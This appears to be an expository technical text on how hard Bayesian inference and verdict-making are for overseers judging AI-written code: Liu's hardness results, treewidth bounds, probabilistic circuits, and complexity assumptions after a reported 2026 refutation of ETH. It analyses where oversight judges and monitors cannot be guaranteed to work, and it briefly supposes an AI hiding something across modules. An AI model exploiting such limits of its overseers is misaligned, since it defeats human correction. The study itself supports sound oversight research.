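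For the code example with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the target is about 4,450. The largest possible weight for the two alarms is 0.64 and the average is 0.051, so each simulated case adds $0.051/0.64 \approx 0.08$ on average, and the first run stops after about 56,000 cases. The second run also fixes "unsafe", which raises the average to 0.42, so about 11,000 cases are enough. Dividing the two estimates gives the posterior of 63%, to within about a tenth of its value. A table with four rows would give the posterior with far less work, but the same procedure would run on a network with thousands of unobserved variables, where the table would be too large to write down.

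In the worst case, the computation the method needs is multiplied by the ratio of largest to smallest probability for every evidence variable and for the hypothesis. In the fault network some of these ratios are 1 to 0, so there is no bound. The number of observations matters as well as determinism, so Huggins is only half right to conclude that inference is tractable as long as the variables stay really random. Each alarm like those in the code example multiplies the worst-case computation by 16, which gives a factor of 256 for two alarms and about $10^{24}$ for twenty.

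A better algorithm could not remove this dependence in general. Kwisthout reports that Dagum and Luby also proved approximation NP-hard for any nonzero spread of probabilities, however small, if the number of evidence variables is unlimited. The fault example shows how weak evidence can have nearly the same effect as a strict rule. Suppose we replace each perfectly reliable test with several poor ones, which report a failure with probability 0.6 if their condition holds ($a$ or $b$, say) and 0.4 if it doesn't. The probability tables then contain no extreme values. With one poor test per condition, both reporting failure, the posterior of $b$ is 59%. With ten per condition, all reporting failure, it is 79%, and as the number rises it approaches the 80% that the perfect tests gave. For a formula with $n$ variables, a few times $n$ poor tests per clause bring the posterior close enough for the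 variable-by-variable argument to work. A judge with many pieces of individually weak evidence can therefore face a problem as hard as a judge with a few strict logical constraints does.

On such a file, the bounded-variance algorithm's running total may climb too slowly to reach the target in a reasonable time. Whoever runs the algorithm can see that the estimate is not ready, and can either wait longer or accept a larger error. Pradhan and Dagum count this as an advantage over earlier samplers, which could return an estimate with no sign of how unreliable it was.

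## Why a correct verdict can be as hard as a posterior

A judge who must approve or reject a piece of code mainly needs to know which side of a threshold the posterior falls on. Deciding this correctly every time is PP-complete when the threshold is one half, but mistakes close to a threshold do little harm. A judge who made only such mistakes would do almost as well as the ideal judge, and might manage it with a rule of thumb that doesn't involve probability. Liu tests this possibility by scoring judges on the payoffs of their verdicts.

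### Payoffs, signals and a known process

Liu's model fixes a finite list of possible states of the world, a prior over them, a finite list of actions, and a positive payoff for each action in each state. Only the evidence varies. The judge receives a signal and a full description of the process that produced it, written as a randomised circuit, which is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates whose inputs are the true state and some random bits. Any computation with a bounded running time can be written as a circuit, so the model covers laboratory procedures, audits and software. The judge's procedure counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in the combined length of the description and the signal.

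Earlier proofs that Bayesian choice is hard relied on long menus of actions or on groups of people who observe one another. Here two states and two actions are enough:

| | Code safe (probability 0.8) | Code unsafe (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Reject** | 0.5 | 1 |

If the judge's probability that the code is safe is $p$, approving gives an average reward of $0.1 + 0.9p$ and rejecting gives $1 - 0.5p$. Approving is better when $p$ is above 9/14, or about 64%.

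Without looking at the signal, a judge who always approves earns $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ on average, and one who always rejects earns 0.6. A judge who knew the state would earn 1, so always approving earns at least 82% of what any judge could earn on average. But after a signal that proves the code unsafe, always approving earns only 0.1, when rejecting would have earned 1. The worst case for always rejecting is a signal that proves the code safe, and even then it earns half of what approving would have earned.

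The signal-blind benchmarks are therefore 0.5 for a guarantee that must hold after every signal and 0.82 for a guarantee on average. Writing $u(a,\theta)$ for the payoff of action $a$ in state $\theta$, and $M_\theta$ for the best payoff in that state, they are

$$\gamma_{\text{signal}} = \max_a \min_\theta \frac{u(a,\theta)}{M_\theta}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{average}} = \frac{\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)}{\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,M_\theta}.$$

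The figures depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change any choice, but it raises the benchmarks to 0.75 and 0.91. So 0.82 is the point above which a judge has to use the evidence, not a measure of how good the judge is.

### Getting every verdict exactly right

Take any logical formula $\varphi$ and build the following circuit. It picks a random setting of the formula's variables and tosses four coins, which have sixteen equally likely outcomes. It then raises an alarm on some of those outcomes:

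| | Code safe | Code unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Setting makes $\varphi$ false | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Setting makes $\varphi$ true | 5 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The alarm has a probability of 35% in either row. After an alarm, the code is safe with probability 4/7 if the top row applied and 5/7 if the bottom row did, but the judge cannot see which one it was. If a fraction $z$ of all settings make $\varphi$ true, the posterior is

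$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \tfrac{4}{7}(1-z) + \tfrac{5}{7}z = \tfrac{4}{7} + \tfrac{z}{7},$$

which equals the threshold of 9/14 exactly when $z$ is one half. The ideal judge therefore approves if most settings satisfy the formula and rejects if most do not. For the fault formula of the previous section, which five of eight settings satisfy, the posterior is 66% and the right verdict is "approve". For a formula that two of eight settings satisfy, it is 61% and the right verdict is "reject".

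A judge who was always right about such alarms could solve the PP-complete majority problem with a single verdict. Liu proves the same for any payoffs where no single action is best in every state, because the circuit can then be built from two beliefs on opposite sides of some threshold. The general proof adds a few extra branches to keep $z$ away from exactly one half, where both verdicts are equally good and the judge's choice would reveal nothing. So, assuming P ≠ PP, a fast judge can always choose exactly right only when one action is best in every state, in which case the judge can simply take that action.

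This circuit has only two possible signals, "alarm" and "no alarm", and the alarm is common, so the difficulty does not come from long or unusual evidence. But an overseer could tolerate the errors, because after an alarm the worse verdict is still worth at least 86% as much as the better one, and the difference vanishes as $z$ approaches one half.

### A guarantee after every signal

Suppose the judge only has to earn some fraction $c$ of the best available payoff after every signal. Always rejecting achieves $c = 0.5$. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic judge achieves $c = 0.51$ for every circuit, and in general none can beat the signal-blind benchmark by any amount.

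The proof uses the judge to search for a satisfying setting. In the fault formula, "($a$ or $b$) and ($b$ or $c$)", making $b$ true leaves a formula that is always true, and making $b$ false leaves "$a$ and $c$". The proof uses a circuit that draws $a$ and $c$ at random. If the code is safe, the circuit raises an alarm when the draw satisfies the formula left when $b$ is true. If the code is unsafe, it raises an alarm when the draw satisfies the formula left when $b$ is false. The 0.51 judge then gives a verdict on an alarm.

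- If the judge approves, the alarm cannot be proof that the code is unsafe, because approving would then earn only a tenth of what was available. So "$b$ false" is not the only option that works, and the search can drop it.
- If the judge rejects, the alarm cannot be proof that the code is safe, because rejecting would then earn only half. The search can drop "$b$ true".

Either way, what remains is satisfiable if the original formula was. Here the alarm makes it 94% probable that the code is safe, but rejecting still earns 56% as much as approving, so the 0.51 judge may reject. If it does, the search drops "$b$ true", although most satisfying settings have $b$ true, and continues with "$a$ and $c$". Splitting on $a$ gives a circuit whose alarm proves the code safe, because no satisfying setting has $a$ false. The judge must then approve, so the search sets $a$ to true. The same happens with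 $c$, and the search ends at a setting that satisfies the formula.

Dagum and Luby's theorem on approximate posteriors relies on the same kind of search and has a similar result. A fast method can guarantee only what it could guarantee without using the evidence.

Choosing at random helps a little. A judge who ignores the signal, approves with probability 5/14 and otherwise rejects can expect about 68% of the best payoff in either state. Guaranteeing a larger share is hard again, assuming that NP contains problems with no fast randomised algorithm whose "yes" answers are always right. Randomness doesn't help a judge who wants the exact best verdict, because every verdict the judge might choose would have to be the best one.

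An obvious objection to the proof is that a judge could misread its alarms and lose nothing in practice. If a formula with sixty variables has only one satisfying setting, an alarm built from it will go off less than once in $10^{18}$ cases.

### A guarantee on average

Scoring the judge on average, with each signal weighted by how often it occurs, removes that objection. Always approving guarantees a score of 0.82. Liu proves that if BPP ≠ SZK, no fast judge can guarantee a higher score for every circuit.

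This proof starts from Statistical Difference, the problem of telling two programs apart by their random outputs. A standard technique first transforms the programs so that their outputs overlap either almost completely or hardly at all. The circuit then runs one program if the code is safe and the other if it is unsafe, and the judge sees the output.

If the outputs hardly overlap, the signal nearly always reveals which state holds. The ideal judge then earns nearly 1, so a judge guaranteed 90% of the ideal payoff earns nearly 0.9. If the outputs overlap almost completely, the signal tells the judge almost nothing, and no judge can earn much more than 0.82, however much computation it uses. Anyone who has the judge's procedure can therefore tell the two cases apart by running it on simulated evidence and measuring its average payoff. By Liu's formula, about 12,400 simulated signals per state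 are enough to get the right answer at least two times in three. A fast judge would thus provide a fast randomised algorithm for a problem believed to have none.

The argument uses the 90% guarantee only where the evidence is nearly conclusive, so every fast judge must do badly on some circuits whose signals would settle the question for a judge with unlimited time. Suppose, for example, that a circuit uses public-key encryption to encrypt the word "safe" or "unsafe", mixing in random bits so that the same word looks different each time. The judge can read the program and the public key, and can run the program as often as it likes. The encrypted message determines the answer, so the ideal judge scores 1. But if the encryption is secure, a fast judge can score practically no more than 0.82.

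Liu extends the theorem to judges who randomly choose one policy for all signals and need only choose a good one with some fixed probability, which can be low. If one policy in ten is good, 21 draws will probably include a good one when the evidence is conclusive, while no policy can look good when the evidence is worthless. The best of the 21 is therefore still enough to solve Statistical Difference.

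These theorems rest on unproved assumptions, though Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in late November 2026. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) also proves that algorithms that can run programs but not look inside them cannot solve every problem in SZK.

### Few possible signals

Liu's positive result also concerns the average payoff. The judge runs the circuit $N$ times with the state set to "safe" and $N$ times with it set to "unsafe", and tallies the signals. When the real signal arrives, the judge looks up its counts. Suppose it came up 30 times in the "safe" runs and 90 times in the "unsafe" runs. Weighting by the prior gives $0.8 \times 30 = 24$ against $0.2 \times 90 = 18$, so the estimated probability that the code is safe is 57%, and the judge rejects. If the signal never came up, the judge takes a default action.

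With $K$ possible signals, the resulting policy earns at least a fraction $c$ of the ideal judge's average payoff, except with probability $\delta$, once

$$N \ge \frac{2U^2 C}{(1-c)^2 V^2}\left(K \ln |A| + \ln \frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $U$ is the largest payoff, $V$ is the best average payoff achievable without using the signal (0.82 in the example), and $C$ is the sum of the squared prior probabilities (0.68). The term in $K$ arises because a policy assigns an action to each signal, which gives $|A|^K$ possible policies. $N$ has to be large enough for every policy's simulated average to be close to its true average. The tally picks the policy with the best simulated average, so that policy's true average is also close to the best possible.

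For $c = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the judge needs about 4,100 simulations per state if there are two possible signals, and about 564,000 if there are a thousand. If the signal consists of sixty yes-or-no findings in any combination, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{20}$. Liu proves that this growth is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for any judge who learns about the circuit only by simulating it in advance. In the worst case, the signals come in pairs whose members point weakly in opposite directions, and the judge has to see each pair many times to learn which member points which way.

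This judge does well on average on the two-signal circuits from the earlier proofs. On the majority circuit, the tally gives the wrong verdict mainly when the posterior is close to 64%, where a mistake does little harm. On the circuit built from a formula with one satisfying setting, the simulations will almost certainly never produce an alarm, so the judge takes the default action. That may be the wrong response to an alarm, but alarms on this circuit are very rare.

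Most evidence in AI oversight is long, so the signal a judge actually sees will almost never have come up in simulation. The judge can avoid this problem by shortening the evidence, for example by recording only how many of the sixty findings were bad. That leaves 61 possible signals and requires about 37,000 simulations per state. The guarantee then compares the judge with an ideal judge who also sees only the count, so it doesn't cover anything lost by ignoring which findings were bad.

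A guarantee on average performance can also allow many of the errors an overseer cares about most. Suppose the evidence always settles whether the code is safe, so that the ideal judge earns 1. A 95% guarantee permits an average loss of 0.05. Approving a piece of unsafe code loses 0.9, and a fifth of the code is unsafe, so the judge could approve more than a quarter of the unsafe code and still meet the guarantee. The signal-blind policy that earns 0.82 approves all the unsafe code. Where one bad approval could be a disaster, the overseer will want a guarantee that holds after every signal, which remains computationally infeasible even with two signals.

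### One judge for every process

The hardness theorems all rule out a single fast procedure that can read the description of any unfamiliar circuit and do well every time. In the encryption example, a fast judge can still do perfectly for any particular key by holding the matching private key. Similarly, an organisation that runs the same scanner on every piece of code can study that scanner for months and build what it learns into a simple rule. The theorems are more relevant to an overseer whose evidence keeps coming from new processes, as when each new model produces different kinds of output and explanation.

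Even a new process may have helpful structure, and Liu mentions cases where a few summary numbers contain all the relevant information. An exponential method may also be usable if the circuit is small.

The judge in this model knows exactly how the evidence is generated, which few overseers do. This strengthens the negative results, because the problem stays hard even when the judge has nothing left to learn about the process. The same theorems apply to a judge who is unsure which of several processes produced the signal, since the judge can combine them into one larger circuit that first picks a process at random.

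The assumption matters a good deal for the positive result, because it requires the judge to be able to produce evidence both with the state set to "safe" and with it set to "unsafe". An overseer who holds an AI's weights can rerun the AI as often as necessary, but cannot learn from this alone how its outputs differ between safe and unsafe code. To learn that, the overseer needs code that is already known to be safe or unsafe and that resembles the code being judged.

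Liu leaves open whether a deterministic judge can beat the average benchmark when there are few possible signals. Simulation cannot settle this, because any finite set of random runs has some chance of being badly unrepresentative, and a deterministic guarantee allows no such chance. Liu conjectures that a fast deterministic method exists, partly because computer scientists widely believe that fast algorithms don't need randomness. Another open question is whether a sender could make a signal harder to interpret by rewriting the circuit without changing any likelihood. Since every theorem here is about the worst case, Liu suggests studying how often hard circuits occur in the kinds of evidence people actually use.

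## Which structures make inference tractable, and what the hardness results assume

The hardness results so far concern judges who must handle any network or any circuit. Some kinds of evidence are much easier to weigh, and an overseer can sometimes arrange to receive evidence of those kinds.

### Clues that fail for unrelated reasons

The easiest file to judge is one whose clues are independent of one another once the hypothesis is fixed. Bayes' rule then turns into addition. The odds of "unsafe" are its probability divided by the probability of "safe", and for clues $e_1, \dots, e_n$

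$$\log\frac{P(U \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{safe} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \log\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{safe})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(e_i \mid U)}{P(e_i \mid \text{safe})}.$$

In base-2 logarithms, the 5% prior from the code example gives a score of −4.25. A scanner that flags 80% of unsafe code and 10% of safe code adds 3 when it raises an alarm and subtracts 2.17 when it doesn't. One alarm brings the score to −1.25, which is a probability of 30%. A second, independent alarm brings it to 1.75, or 77%.

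A hundred such clues take a hundred additions, however improbable the file as a whole.

An overseer can aim for this arrangement by choosing checks that go wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a scanner, a test suite from another team and a reviewing model from another developer. It isn't enough to assume that the checks are independent. In the five-variable version of the example, where an unfamiliar library could cause both alarms, the correct answer was 63%.

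Looking up the library makes the two alarms independent again, so their evidence can be added. Each alarm then adds 1.4 bits if the library is unfamiliar and 4 bits if it is familiar. The posterior after both alarms is 27% in the first case and 93% in the second.

### Eliminating one variable at a time

If nobody can look up the library, the evaluator has to sum over it, but the sum can be short. Variable elimination deals with the unobserved variables one by one. The evaluator starts with $V$, whether the request was vague, and recovers the 5% prior:

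$$0.3 \times 0.12 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.05.$$

The evaluator next sums over the library. If the code is safe, both alarms go off with probability $0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.02$. If it is unsafe, both go off with probability 0.64, whatever the library. Multiplying by the priors gives $0.05 \times 0.64 = 0.032$ for unsafe code and $0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.019$ for safe code, so the probability that the code is unsafe is 63%, as before. The earlier table paired every value of $V$ with every value of $L$, but elimination sums over each variable separately. Thirty unobserved variables as loosely connected as these therefore take about thirty short sums instead of a table with a billion rows.

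In general, to eliminate a variable one multiplies the tables that mention it, adds up over its values, and keeps the result as a new table over the other variables involved. The cost depends on the largest table that comes up along the way. If there are $n$ variables with $k$ values each, and no step involves more than $w+1$ variables at once, the whole calculation takes about

$$n \cdot k^{\,w+1}$$

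steps. The treewidth of the network is the smallest $w$ that any order of elimination can achieve.

An equivalent definition of treewidth uses the graph directly. We link any two parents that share a child, because the child's table includes both, and ignore the directions of the arrows, which gives the moralised graph. We then cover this graph with overlapping groups of variables, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree. Every linked pair must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag, minus one, in the arrangement that makes this size smallest. The code example needs the bags $\{V,U\}$, $\{U,L,F\}$ and $\{U,L,W\}$, so its treewidth is 2.

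Elimination takes about 200 steps for 50 binary variables in a chain, which has treewidth 1. For the same number of variables, it takes about 800 steps at treewidth 3 and about $10^{14}$ at treewidth 40. At a billion steps a second, $10^{14}$ steps take about a day, if the computer can store tables with two trillion entries. A hundred variables at treewidth 80 would take billions of years. Elimination remains tractable if treewidth grows slowly with the network. If the treewidth $w$ is about $\log_2 n$ for $n$ binary variables, elimination takes about $2n^2$ steps.

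Efficient elimination also requires finding a good order. For any fixed limit on treewidth, an algorithm can find one in time proportional to the size of the graph, but Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009), in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*, call this algorithm impractical because of its very large constants. People use heuristics instead.

For an overseer, low treewidth means that each part of the work connects to the rest through a narrow interface. If an AI writes a program in fifty modules, a judge can process the evidence module by module when each one depends on two or three earlier ones in a regular pattern, but not when they all call one another.

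A single hidden cause that affects every variable makes inference only modestly harder. Suppose the same AI wrote all fifty modules and may or may not be trying to hide something. Adding that one variable to every bag raises the treewidth by at most 1, which doubles the work. Ten such unknowns multiply the work by about a thousand. Many criss-crossing dependencies are far worse. In a random graph where variables have more than one neighbour each on average, treewidth grows in proportion to the number of variables.

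### Long tables and probabilistic circuits

The node an overseer asks about often has many parents. For example, whether a program is safe may depend on all fifty of its modules. A single "safe" node would then need a table with $2^{50}$ rows and would link every module to every other. If the program is safe exactly when all its modules are, a chain of small nodes avoids this. The first node is "modules 1 and 2 are safe", the next is "modules 1 to 3 are safe", and so on, and each has only two parents.

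That works because "all of them" is a simple rule. When a table is too long to write out and is given as a formula or program instead, inference can be hard even if the graph is a tree before the parents are linked to each other. Suppose $n$ independent faults, each present with probability 1/2, are all parents of a single node that is true when a formula $\varphi$ is true. The graph is a star, but computing the probability of the central node means counting the settings of the faults that satisfy $\varphi$. *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints* (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues, 2014) shows that inference on such trees is #P-hard.

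They also found a large class of long tables that still allow inference in polynomial time. This holds if the graph has low treewidth without the extra links between parents, and each table depends only on how many of the parents are true. A rule that depends only on how many of fifty checks failed needs 51 numbers. The result also holds if the parents are divided into a fixed number of groups and the table depends on the count in each group. A table for fifty findings, split into 17 minor, 17 moderate and 16 severe ones, needs $18 \times 18 \times 17 = 5{,}508$ numbers.

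Inference can stay tractable for an overseer who scores a case by counting findings of each severity. It may become intractable if the overseer instead feeds fifty facts into an opaque risk model. Running the model on known facts is quick, but when many of the facts are uncertain, the overseer needs the model's average output over all the ways they could turn out.

A probabilistic circuit avoids the long sum by storing the distribution in a form that makes sums easy. It is an expression made of additions and multiplications, under two rules: factors that are multiplied together share no variables, and terms that are added together cover the same variables. In the fault example, the distribution after both tests fail is

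$$\tfrac{4}{5}\,[b]\left(\tfrac12[a]+\tfrac12[\bar a]\right)\left(\tfrac12[c]+\tfrac12[\bar c]\right)+\tfrac{1}{5}\,[\bar b]\,[a]\,[c],$$

where $[a]$ is 1 if fault $a$ is present and $[\bar a]$ is 1 if it is absent. To ignore a variable, set both of its brackets to 1. The probability of $a$ is therefore $\tfrac45 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac15 = \tfrac35$, from a single pass through the expression. A posterior is the ratio of two such passes, whose cost is proportional to the size of the circuit.

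A circuit can be small even when treewidth is large. Suppose all a judge knows about fifty components is that an even number are faulty. Any two components remain dependent given the state of the other 48, so a graph over the fifty variables must link every pair, and its treewidth is 49. A circuit can represent the same distribution with about a hundred small sums, because it can process the components in order and record only whether the number of faults so far is odd or even.

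No fast procedure can turn every Bayesian network into a small circuit unless counting is easy, because the circuit would give the posterior quickly. But an overseer who commissions a model of how some evidence arises could require a small circuit from the start. Computing posteriors would then be fast, though the overseer would still have to check whether the model is accurate.

### The 2010 theorem on treewidth

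Low treewidth makes inference tractable. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves a kind of converse, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that for some constant $c > 1$, solving 3SAT with $n$ variables takes at least about $c^n$ steps. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which could still be true if 3SAT had an algorithm that was faster than exponential but slower than any polynomial.

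Their proof translates constraint satisfaction into inference. A constraint satisfaction problem asks for values of some variables such that certain pairs of values are compatible. In map colouring, for example, neighbouring countries must have different colours. Each country becomes a node whose possible colours are equally likely, and each border becomes a node that is true when the two countries' colours differ. Further nodes combine the border nodes, so that the last one is true only if every border node is true. The probability that this last node is true is nonzero exactly when a valid colouring exists.

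The final check needs care because a single "and" node with every border as a parent would link all the borders and greatly increase the treewidth. Even a shallow tree of "and" nodes could do this. The proof therefore takes a tree of bags for the map and arranges the "and" nodes along it, which raises the treewidth by at most a constant.

Dániel Marx had already shown, assuming ETH, that constraint satisfaction takes a long time on graphs of high treewidth, and the translation carries this over to inference. Write $G$ for the moralised graph of a network, $w$ for its treewidth and $\|B\|$ for the length of the network's description. Then no algorithm that accepts every network runs in time

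$$f(G)\cdot \|B\|^{\,o(w/\log w)},$$

where $f$ is any computable function and $o(x)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than $x$. Variable elimination has an exponent of about $w$, so the theorem left little room for improvement.

Inference can still be easy in some networks of high treewidth. Kwisthout and Bodlaender point out that it is trivial on any graph if the tables make all the variables independent. Marx's argument also assumes no limit on how many values a variable can take, whereas most variables in the examples above are yes-or-no.

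### The refutation of ETH

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted ETH. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and Anthropic has a computer-checked proof. Both algorithms count the satisfying settings of a formula as well as deciding whether there are any. Their running time, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, is

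$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, which contradicts ETH. Since an exact posterior is a ratio of two counts, the speed-up also applies to exact inference in the networks that encode such formulas.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with the same formula as in the fault example, "($a$ or $b$) and ($b$ or $c$)". The two clauses share $b$, so one cannot count the settings for each separately and multiply. The method introduces a dial $T$. In the second clause only, it replaces $b$ by the blend $(1-T)\,b + T\,c$. Give each clause a score of 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, written as a polynomial so that blends have scores too. Then multiply the two scores and add up over all eight settings. The total is

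$$5 - 2T.$$

At $T = 0$ this is the true count, 5. At $T = 1$ the second clause mentions only $c$, so the problem splits into one part with three good settings and another with one, giving a total of $3 \times 1 = 3$. The line has slope −2, so following it back to $T = 0$ gives 5. With a large formula the line becomes a curve of high degree, and the algorithm reconstructs it from its height, slope and higher derivatives at values of $T$ where the problem nearly splits. Most of the computation goes into finding these derivatives and handling the links that remain.

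No judge will benefit from OpenAI's algorithms, because both try every setting of the variables on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out the input sizes below which they do this. One tries every setting on every formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The other, which achieves the running time above, does so whenever there are fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses in total.

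Anthropic's algorithm is also impractical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that the algorithm outperforms the best earlier methods on general 3SAT only beyond about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, and lowered this crossover point to about $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. By his calculations, no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can outperform those methods below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

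The 2010 theorem assumes ETH, which is false, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. There is also no new reason to think the conclusion is false, since nobody has found a fast way to do inference at high treewidth.

### Rebuilding the bound on other assumptions

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). It states that for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$. The new algorithms divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $n$, so they are consistent with SH. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3SAT with $L$ replaced by the number of variables. They then recover weaker versions of many results that had rested on ETH.

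Their method also gives a bound for inference, which is not among their examples. Let $s$ be the number of variables plus the number of clauses in a 3SAT formula. The Bayesian network that encodes the formula has only binary variables and at most a constant multiple of $s$ nodes, and a graph's treewidth $w$ is always less than its number of nodes. So an algorithm that handled every network in time $2^{w^{0.99}}$, times a polynomial in the network's size, would solve 3SAT in time $2^{O(s^{0.99})}$ times a polynomial. SH rules this out, and the same argument holds for any other exponent below 1.

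This version is weaker in that it doesn't exclude an exponent such as $w/\log_2 w$, which is only 7.5 when $w = 40$. Another surviving conjecture, CNF-SETH, does exclude such exponents. It states that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves SAT with clauses of any length in time $(2-\varepsilon)^n$ times a polynomial. According to *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (2026), nobody had refuted it as of November.

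To apply it, we build each clause as a chain of "or" nodes with two parents each, and join the clauses by a chain of "and" nodes. Each bag contains all $n$ variables of the formula plus three other nodes, with successive bags moving along the chains. Since the bags hold $n+3$ nodes, the treewidth is at most $n+2$. Inference in time $1.99^w$ times a polynomial would therefore solve SAT in time $1.99^n$ times a polynomial. If CNF-SETH is true, no algorithm for arbitrary networks can lower the base 2 in variable elimination's $2^{w+1}$.

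Neither argument proves the 2010 theorem itself, which allows any factor $f(G)$ that depends only on the graph. A better starting point for that proof is Clique, the problem of taking $N$ points, with links between some pairs, and finding $k$ that are all linked to one another. The network has $k$ nodes, each with a value drawn at random from the $N$ points. For each pair of these nodes, another node is true if the two chosen points are linked, and a chain of "and" nodes combines the results. The last node in the chain has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when $k$ mutually linked points exist.

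The graph of this network depends only on $k$, its treewidth is between $k-1$ and $k+2$, and its tables grow only as $N^2$. So an inference algorithm running in time $f(G) \cdot \|B\|^{o(w)}$ would solve Clique in time $F(k) \cdot N^{o(k)}$ for some computable $F$.

After ETH was refuted, Stefan Szeider proposed a conjecture about whether Clique has such an algorithm, called the $k \times k$ Clique Hypothesis. It concerns points arranged in $k$ rows of $k$, where the task is to pick one from each row so that all the picks are linked to each other. Trying every choice takes $k^k$ steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm reduces the exponent by more than a constant factor. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that the hypothesis rules out solving Clique in time $F(k) \cdot N^{o(k)}$, and that the new SAT algorithms are not known to refute it. The 2010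 bound therefore holds under this hypothesis, without the $\log w$.

A weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], gives a weaker result. The assumption states that no algorithm solves Clique in time $F(k) \cdot N^c$ with the same $c$ for every $k$, and Molter likens its importance for this branch of complexity theory to that of P ≠ NP. If it holds, the same construction shows that no inference algorithm runs in time $f(G)$ times a fixed polynomial in the size of the network.

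### Whether some tangled networks are easy

All these bounds apply to algorithms that must work on every network. They leave open whether inference is always easy on some family of graphs with unbounded treewidth. If such a family exists, an overseer could require evidence to have that structure. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha asked this question for binary variables in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2008), and their main answer does not depend on ETH.

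The proof uses undirected models, in which each linked pair of variables has a table of non-negative weights and the probability of a setting of the variables is proportional to the product of its weights. It has four steps.

1. Some hard logical problems have planar graphs, meaning graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, and inference on those graphs would solve them.
2. Every planar graph is a minor of a square grid of moderate size. That is, one can get it from the grid by deleting points and links and by merging linked points.
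3. A grid is in turn a minor of every graph whose treewidth is high enough.
4. Inference on a graph is at least as hard as inference on its minors. To delete a link, set all its weights to 1. To merge two points, give weight 0 to any setting where they differ.

So a method that ran in time polynomial in the treewidth on any family of graphs with growing treewidth would also be fast on the hard planar problems. But this requires finding the right deletions and merges for each problem size. The proof therefore assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, which means that some problems in NP can't be solved even with a different polynomial-size algorithm for each input length. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and the refutation of ETH does not refute it.

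For planar graphs, no other assumption is necessary. For general graphs, the third step also requires that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid grow only polynomially with the grid's size. This was a conjecture in 2008, and Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved it. The 2008 paper also used ETH to obtain sharper bounds, which are no longer supported. One example was that the time on planar graphs grows at least as fast as $2^{c\sqrt{w}}$ for some constant $c$.

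The result carries over to Bayesian networks with evidence. Each variable of the undirected model becomes a fair coin, and each linked pair gets a common child that the judge observes to be true. The child's probability of being true, given its parents' values, is proportional to the pair's weight for those values. Each child is connected only to its two parents, so adding the children doesn't raise the treewidth if it was already at least 2. In oversight, the coins correspond to unknown faults and the children to test results that each depend on two faults. No high-treewidth pattern of pairs makes the posterior easy to compute for all possible tests.

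The condition "for all possible tests" is an important limit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left open the case where the weights in each table stay within a fixed range of one another, which is closer to most real evidence. An overseer whose evidence has a complex structure may still have probabilities that make inference tractable, but the shape of the graph can't guarantee this.

### The assumptions in December 2026

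The table lists the main results so far and their assumptions. "Fast" means in polynomial time, and running times omit polynomial factors.

| Result | Assumption | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method guarantees posteriors to within any error below 1/2 | P ≠ NP | Open |
| No fast judge gets every verdict exactly right | P ≠ PP | Open |
| No fast judge beats the signal-blind average on every circuit | BPP ≠ SZK | Open |
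| Treewidth theorem of 2010, original proof | ETH | Refuted, October 2026 |
| The same theorem, by way of Clique | $k \times k$ Clique Hypothesis | Open |
| No inference in time $2^{w^{1-\varepsilon}}$ | SH | Open |
| No inference in time $(2-\varepsilon)^w$ | CNF-SETH | Open |
| No family of high-treewidth graphs is easy for all tables | NP ⊄ P/poly | Open |

Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling in late November that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The nearest published result, VP ≠ VNP, establishes less about running times than its fame suggests. Aaronson gives the better of the two lower bounds as roughly $2^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$ arithmetic operations, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential.

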